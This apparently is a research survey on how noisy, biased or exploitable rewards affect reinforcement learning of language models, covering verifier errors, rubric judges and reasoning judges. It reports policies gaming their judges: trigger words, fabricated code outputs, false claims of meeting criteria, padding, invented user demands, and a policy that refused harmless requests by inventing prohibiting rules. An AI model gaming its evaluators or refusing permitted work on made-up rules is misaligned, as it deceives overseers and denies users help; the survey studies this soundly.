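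Rad and colleagues predict that for any positive J, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping unit test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
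|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J determined the direction of learning, as predicted. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The GRPO formula can account for this. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it gives a gap of 1.56 for false negatives and 0.68 for false positives, because accepting most wrong programs greatly increases the variance of the reward. The order reverses when a policy is nearly perfect. At an accuracy of 95%, the gap is 0.66 for false negatives and 2.47 for false positives.

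### Whether the lost accuracy comes back

The noisy policies were still behind when Rad and colleagues' runs ended, so the runs couldn't show whether those policies would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with artificial noise and varying the number of responses per question. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computing power.

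In theory, a KL penalty can make the gap permanent. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such a penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which GRPO settles. In the formula for the optimal policy with raw rewards of 0 and 1, random errors change the multiplier on the odds of a right answer from exp(1/β) to exp(J/β). At β = 0.2, a policy that starts with 20% accuracy would end at 97% with a perfect judge and at 75% with a J of 0.5. At β = 0.04, both would exceed 99.9%. With the small penalties that developers often use, limited training time is probably a more important cause of the gap.

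If a developer knows the error rates, a simple correction removes the bias:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

For the judge on MATH-500, the correction sets the reward at 1.32 for an accepted answer and −0.67 for a rejected one, so that right answers earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0. But it shifts and scales every reward in a group alike, so GRPO's normalization would cancel it. Gupta and Joshi note that developers have to apply the correction after normalization, where it works much like a higher learning rate. El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding when they used it with real reward models.

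The effects of random noise are not always mild. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs with random flips. They also describe an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The larger drop from reversing individual responses contradicts Lv and colleagues, who expected such noise to have little effect on final performance.

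Cai and colleagues also found larger losses than Lv and colleagues did, but some of the noise in Cai's study depended on an answer's format. For instance, a grading rule may reject 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. A policy can learn to avoid that error by simplifying its fractions, so a theory of random noise doesn't cover it.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or the response, so its rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

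The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers could plant one error at a time and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, then tested them on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
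|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

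Random errors delayed learning, but the policies usually came close to the accuracy of the clean run. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers. The systematic false negatives in the table did even less damage, because the policies stopped using the formula marker and then learned normally.

Even a checker that rejected every answer in English delayed training without preventing it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. A policy that avoids false negatives in these ways still has to answer correctly to earn reward. But if the checker rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't avoid rejection and learns nothing in that subject.

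Accuracy leveled off when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the four responses to a problem nearly always earned the same reward and their advantages were zero. Training no longer favored exact calculation. Accuracy also leveled off when the checker accepted "Certainly". The policy opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but getting the sum right earned no extra reward.

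With "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues' rule would not have predicted this. The checker never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 minus the false positive rate and could not become negative. The rule fails because it assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

The pattern held across three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depended on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

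### What separated a plateau from a collapse

Egashira and colleagues introduced a measure called conditional advantage to explain the difference between the two words. It is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the responses containing the trigger. If two of four answers are right, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −0.33.

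Multiplying this number by the trigger phrase's frequency gives the phrase's covariance with the clean advantage. By the covariance rule, a positive covariance means that correct rewards alone would make the phrase more common, at least at first.

The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
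|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to accompany right answers produced plateaus, whether they were common or rare. For example, the policy used "to the result" at each addition and still did the arithmetic. The common phrase "reason step by", which tended to accompany wrong answers, caused a collapse in which the policy repeated the prompt's instructions and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it.

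A trigger phrase always earns full reward, but a rare one probably doesn't have time to spread before honest answers earn almost as much. As the policy improves, the trigger's advantage over the average of the other answers shrinks from two standard deviations when 20% of them are right to a third of a standard deviation when 90% are right.

The initial error rate therefore predicted the outcome of training poorly. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" began at similar frequencies but ended at 0.68 and 0.02. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but results were worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. A one-sided error apparently teaches a policy to overestimate or underestimate.

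Errors triggered by length did less damage. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a set interval, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Wider intervals were easier to hit and could raise the rate to about 50%. The worst intervals were around 300 tokens, the length that answers reached in clean training anyway. A narrow range of lengths seems hard for a policy to hit. A judge that always scores longer answers higher sets an easier target, because any increase in length raises the reward.

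Using a perfect checker in one step out of ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Evidence beyond arithmetic

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while exploitable false positives led to plateaus or collapses. These are false positives whose triggers the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce them.

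Systematic errors that a policy could not exploit had milder effects. In one coding experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out tests, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Performance fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the keys and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

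The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

AI judges tend to accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting right ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a language model on checking its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The model rejected few right answers but caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, so its J was about 0.1 at best. The paper recommends trusting a verifier's rejections and treating the answers it accepts as undecided.

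### When a wrong reward does no harm

Some errors are harmless, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy in which each response's log-weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The log-weight of a common response with a fairly good reward can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare response with an excellent reward.

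Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284. The mediocre answer soon dominates, which raises the average reward to nearly 0.8 and leaves the best answer with a small advantage and an even smaller probability. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay the best answer's growth for arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start.

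A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the delay. The average reward becomes −0.98, and only the best answer becomes more likely. Underrating common, fairly good answers can therefore help if the policy sometimes produces better ones.

The same effect appeared when the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. There were exceptions, including cases in which the policy learned only with partial credit.

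An error usually makes no difference if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training makes that response rarer anyway. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer, so it offers little protection against a loophole that is rare at the start of a long run.

A judge's preference for padding is still not useful. A judge that overrates a common but poor answer can delay learning even when the best answer still scores higher, for the same reason that a mediocre answer can delay it.

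### From yes-or-no rewards to graded preferences

The argument about random noise also applies to graded scores, where noise slows learning without favoring any style. J doesn't apply there because it measures only how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. When two essays are both good, a judge may still consistently prefer the one with more bold type, and J would not measure that preference.

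Conditional advantage has a graded equivalent, with quality in place of correctness. If longer answers are better at the start of training, a bonus for length should do little damage early on and may even help. It does damage later if the policy keeps lengthening its answers after they stop improving.

Unlike a yes-or-no checker's error, a graded judge's bonus for a word can still affect training after every answer is right. A yes-or-no checker gives a right answer 1 whether or not it includes "Certainly". A graded judge that adds 0.2 for the word would give these answers 1.2 and 1, so training would still favor the word. GRPO would magnify the bonus's effect late in training, when the answers in a group differ little in quality.

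One of Egashira and colleagues' more reassuring results is that the policy did not exploit "python" when the word triggered a false positive only half the time. A wrong answer with the trigger then earned 0.5 on average, less than a right answer, so the incentive to use the trigger faded as the policy improved. The incentive to satisfy a mild graded preference doesn't fade in this way, because a policy can satisfy it and answer correctly too.

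Graded scores are also safer because a right answer with the favored word still earns more than a wrong answer with it, so training still rewards correctness. A small graded bonus should therefore rarely cause the plateaus seen in arithmetic. The policy will more likely improve in substance while its style drifts, unless the style itself lowers quality.

There is less direct evidence on graded rewards. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions and gave the 85% model's policy a net advantage of only 4 points over the 75% model's. The policy trained with the 65% model was much worse. These accuracies combine random and systematic errors, so the experiment can't show which kind caused the decline.

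Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. A reward model's accuracy correlated weakly with the policy's improvement, and in some cases negatively. Ignoring mistakes on responses that scored below the policy's average usually made accuracy a better predictor, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

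## Rubric rewards checked against stronger judges, 2026

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with a list of narrow ones. Length or bold type can easily sway a judge that scores a whole answer, but its biases should matter less if it only has to decide whether the answer gives the maximum dose of a drug. Gunjal and colleagues made this argument as part of their case for rubric rewards in 2025.

In the first results, rubrics helped judges of every size tell a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately worsened one, and small judges improved most. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, policies trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on a judge's direct ratings. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so any habit it favored could have raised both the rewards and the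 scores.

Some rubrics also list things an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 3 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 1 for mentioning fluids and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that mentions fluids but not aspirin or emergency care earns 3 of 6 points, a reward of 0.5. If it adds "watch your baby closely" and a lenient judge accepts this as emergency advice, the reward doubles to 1. The judge's bias affects the reward through how literally it interprets each criterion.

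Judges can be biased even when the criteria are fully objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program if it had written the program. Most other judges showed a much smaller effect. On a separate instruction-following test, rubrics produced less self-preference than direct comparisons of two answers.

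### A cheap judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, the model Liu and colleagues had chosen as their gold standard. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and only 76% in science.

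To follow reward hacking during training, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion that even one panel judge accepts doesn't count as exploited.

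| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. The policy's answers vary between checkpoints, so the judge will newly credit some criteria by chance. Suppose chance produces 20 false credits in every interval. If genuine improvements then fall from 30 to 10 per interval, the rate rises from 40% to 67%.

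The reward curves are better evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter, but its listed scores give 19%) and remained well above its starting point. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

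The researchers also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the policy couldn't see the rubric. This drop reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in all four main runs.

### Answers that almost meet a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the training judge wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two symptoms where the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a general mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of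 these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges.

All these errors reward a policy for mentioning many relevant points without being exact about any of them, and it can do this on almost every prompt.

A policy can also just claim that it has met the criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes policies that misled the judge by writing sentences such as "all instructions are followed." Adding two criteria that had the judge check for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments. But *OPD Before RL* (2026) found similar claims in responses that lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required. By step 600, all eight responses to a prompt received full credit in 41% of groups, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between them.

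### The same judges without the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it compared them without the rubric.

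| Average rating without the rubric, 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy went from meeting 28% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 43%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%.

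For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the "contains" criteria tended to give longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), with more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was almost zero, which suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

The instructions to the judges contributed to the reversal too. Judges were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The factual correctness score depended on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims scores 5 and an answer with 30 claims scores 3. That is a defensible way to grade medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might have preferred the longer answers. The effect was much weaker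 on HealthBench's prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Its experiments started from an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without analyzing it, raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore miss the main decision and recover the lost reward by mentioning a few extra items.

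Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer made the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

| Change to the training | Score on the separate criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Limit on length, which made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Credit only when every criterion in a group is met | 34.9 |
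| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |

Changing how the criteria combine helped much more than shortening the answers, but no version came close to the untrained model's 54.1.

### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by changing them at every step. Many rubrics share general criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy can satisfy that criterion by opening every response with a bulleted summary. If the rubric never changes, the summary earns reward every time.

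Researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold standard. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the model's answers to questions outside the training data. On difficult HealthBench questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

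With Rubric Dropout, the training code removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria before calculating the reward. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly, then draws a new selection at the next step.

| Policy and subject | Peak gold score without dropout | Average gold score, steps 400–600: no dropout, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 |
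| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria removed, the large science policy still fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a policy that scored 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

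The medical gains may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. It averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs, though the large science policy's gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance.

Dropout can't remove a judge's bias. If each criterion stays in the rubric with probability 1 − f, every criterion's average contribution to the reward is multiplied by 1 − f, so their relative sizes stay the same. Dropout does change the noise. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only when that criterion is present, whereas a generally better answer gains from almost any selection. But dropout offers no protection if the judge is, say, 10 percentage points more likely to credit any criterion when the answer is long, because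 every selection of criteria then contains the same bias.

Removing similar rubric criteria together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick, raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training starts.

### Can a biased judge bend the curve?

Yang and colleagues attribute the diverging curves to reward hacking, not judge bias. They argue that a biased judge would shift its curve by a constant amount, so it couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

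This is correct for a uniform bias. If a judge adds 0.1 to every answer, its curve sits 0.1 too high throughout, and GRPO cancels the offset. But a bias toward a particular feature grows with the share of answers that have the feature:

judge's average score = average quality + δ × share of answers with the feature

Suppose training raises the share of padded answers from 10% to 90%, and an answer without padding has a quality of 0.60.

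| Effect of padding | Training judge's score | Gold judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers quality by 0.1; training judge adds 0.3; gold judge is accurate | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.51 |
| Doesn't affect quality; training judge adds 0.2; gold judge subtracts 0.1 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.51 | 0.60 to 0.60 |
| Lowers quality by 0.1; both judges add 0.3 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.51 |

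In the top row, the curves diverge because the policy has learned to exploit bias in the training judge. Wang and colleagues reproduced this kind of hacking by planting biases in rubric judges. The middle row has the same two curves with no loss of quality. In the bottom row, quality falls but the curves don't show it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the gold judge's errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers. Late in the ordinary science run, every answer hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Few readers would consider these answers better, so the science decline is almost certainly real. The medical decline was only about 3 points, and a mild bias against long answers by the gold judge could account for some of it.

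### When the gold standard is another judge

The GPT-4o-mini curves have the same general shape as those of Gao and colleagues from 2022. In both, the proxy score rises while the gold score peaks and then falls. Other details also match. A better judge delayed or prevented the decline, as larger reward models did in 2022. The exploitation rate grew similarly in policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues also found that policy size made little difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty with a β of 0.04 protected the policy only by keeping it close to the untrained model. The 2022 formulas can't be checked against these curves because the newer papers plot scores against training steps instead of KL divergence.

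The 2022 gold model defined true quality within its experiment, but a panel of frontier models used as the gold standard only estimates quality and can share the training judge's biases.

Frontier judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

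n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For these three judges, that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Using frontier judges from different companies hardly helped, since they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. On one set of language questions, their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

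This makes the good results for GPT-OSS-120B harder to interpret. Its score may have stayed close to the panel's because it made few errors, or partly because the panel made the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones, so a panel should expose a weak judge's errors much more easily than a strong judge's.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts using macro-F1, a score out of 100 for how well a grader identifies both met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts' grades therefore support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini as a training judge. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits counted as exploitation in its runs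 may have been correct. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades the long answers of a policy trained on rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence that the choice of gold judge matters. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a smaller loss on the separate medical criteria than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%, so a researcher using only one of them would have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

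## Judges that reason before they score, 2026

A judge that works through an answer before scoring it has more chance to notice padding or an empty claim. In earlier tests with stock opening phrases, reasoning helped some judges and made others worse, but those tests used fixed responses. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reported on policies trained against reasoning judges for hundreds of steps. Reasoning appeared to have solved the problem when they scored the policies with their gold standard, but not when they read the answers.

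### Two kinds of judge, one gold standard

The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce its scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores. The researchers trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

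Both kinds of judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on fixed data. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, the reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, and the reasoning judge with 8 billion scored 89.3.

Every non-reasoning judge failed in training. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but by the end gpt-oss-120b rated their answers very poorly. With larger judges, gpt-oss-120b's ratings peaked higher and declined later.

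A KL penalty didn't stop the Llama policy from hacking the largest non-reasoning judge at any of the strengths the researchers tried (β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). GRPO's rescaling of rewards may explain this, since it can make a trick's advantage outweigh the penalty.

Training against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, produced policies whose scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with their training rewards, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, only lessened the decline in those scores.

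### High scores for refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and praised its own refusal as correct. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy claimed it was not allowed to write essays. gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule in its reasoning and gave the refusal a 9.

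The judge's prompt already warned about answers written to get a high score. The researchers added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the same model's rubric scores stayed close to those of a frontier panel.

The sudden acceleration late in training probably occurred because the policy learned the strategy, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Some of the slower rise before it may have been real improvement.

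The training judge and gpt-oss-120b both rewarded these refusals, so their scores rose together, and comparing them couldn't reveal the decline in quality. A rising gold score is evidence of improvement only if the gold standard doesn't share the weakness the policy is exploiting.

### Near the top of Arena-Hard

A different judge didn't expose the problem either. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on the second version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. They also tested a second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The table gives scores with style control.

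| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on pairwise comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 13.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched o3 and far outscored Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from the same company. Without style control, the policy trained on pairwise comparisons scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of o3 on both sets. Style control, which corrects for features such as length and formatting but not for invented instructions, lowered those scores by 8 and 11 points. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models.

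The pairwise policy also invented requirements, but it used them against its competitor, the baseline o3-mini. One prompt asked for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then added detailed formatting demands as if they came from the user, followed by an answer that met them. GPT-4.1 treated the demands as genuine and faulted o3-mini for ignoring them.

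### Copying the gold judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the reasoning ones produced higher gold scores.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | Peaked, then fell |
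| 8B, distilled from short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Worst hacking of the three distilled 8B judges |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the long-reasoning judge on average |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement score on fixed data didn't predict whether training against it would succeed. Three of these judges scored about 86, but their policies had three different outcomes. Lyu and colleagues found something similar with judges that check mathematics answers. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's answers, yet it was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate and was exploited in only one.

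Rubrics improved the non-reasoning judge's agreement but didn't prevent hacking. The pattern also held with pairwise comparison, where a response's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group. Training against the reasoning judge again produced a policy with a high gold score, while training against the non-reasoning judge led to severe hacking. Pairwise training took about six times as long, so the researchers tried it only on a small scale.

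Access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made the largest difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising how a judge reasons, not just its final score, can be critical. A less encouraging explanation also fits their results. The judge may have copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that the same answers mislead both. Human ratings of the different policies' answers could help separate these explanations, but the study has none beyond the researchers' own inspection.

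### A study with the opposite ranking

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a reasoning model used as the reward also worked on tasks without checkable answers. But Raychev and colleagues got less favorable results when they compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges in creative writing. At every size, reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak by the gold standard, with an average advantage of 126 Elo points over all eight. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

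More training could make a reasoning judge worse as a source of reward. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the stronger policy.

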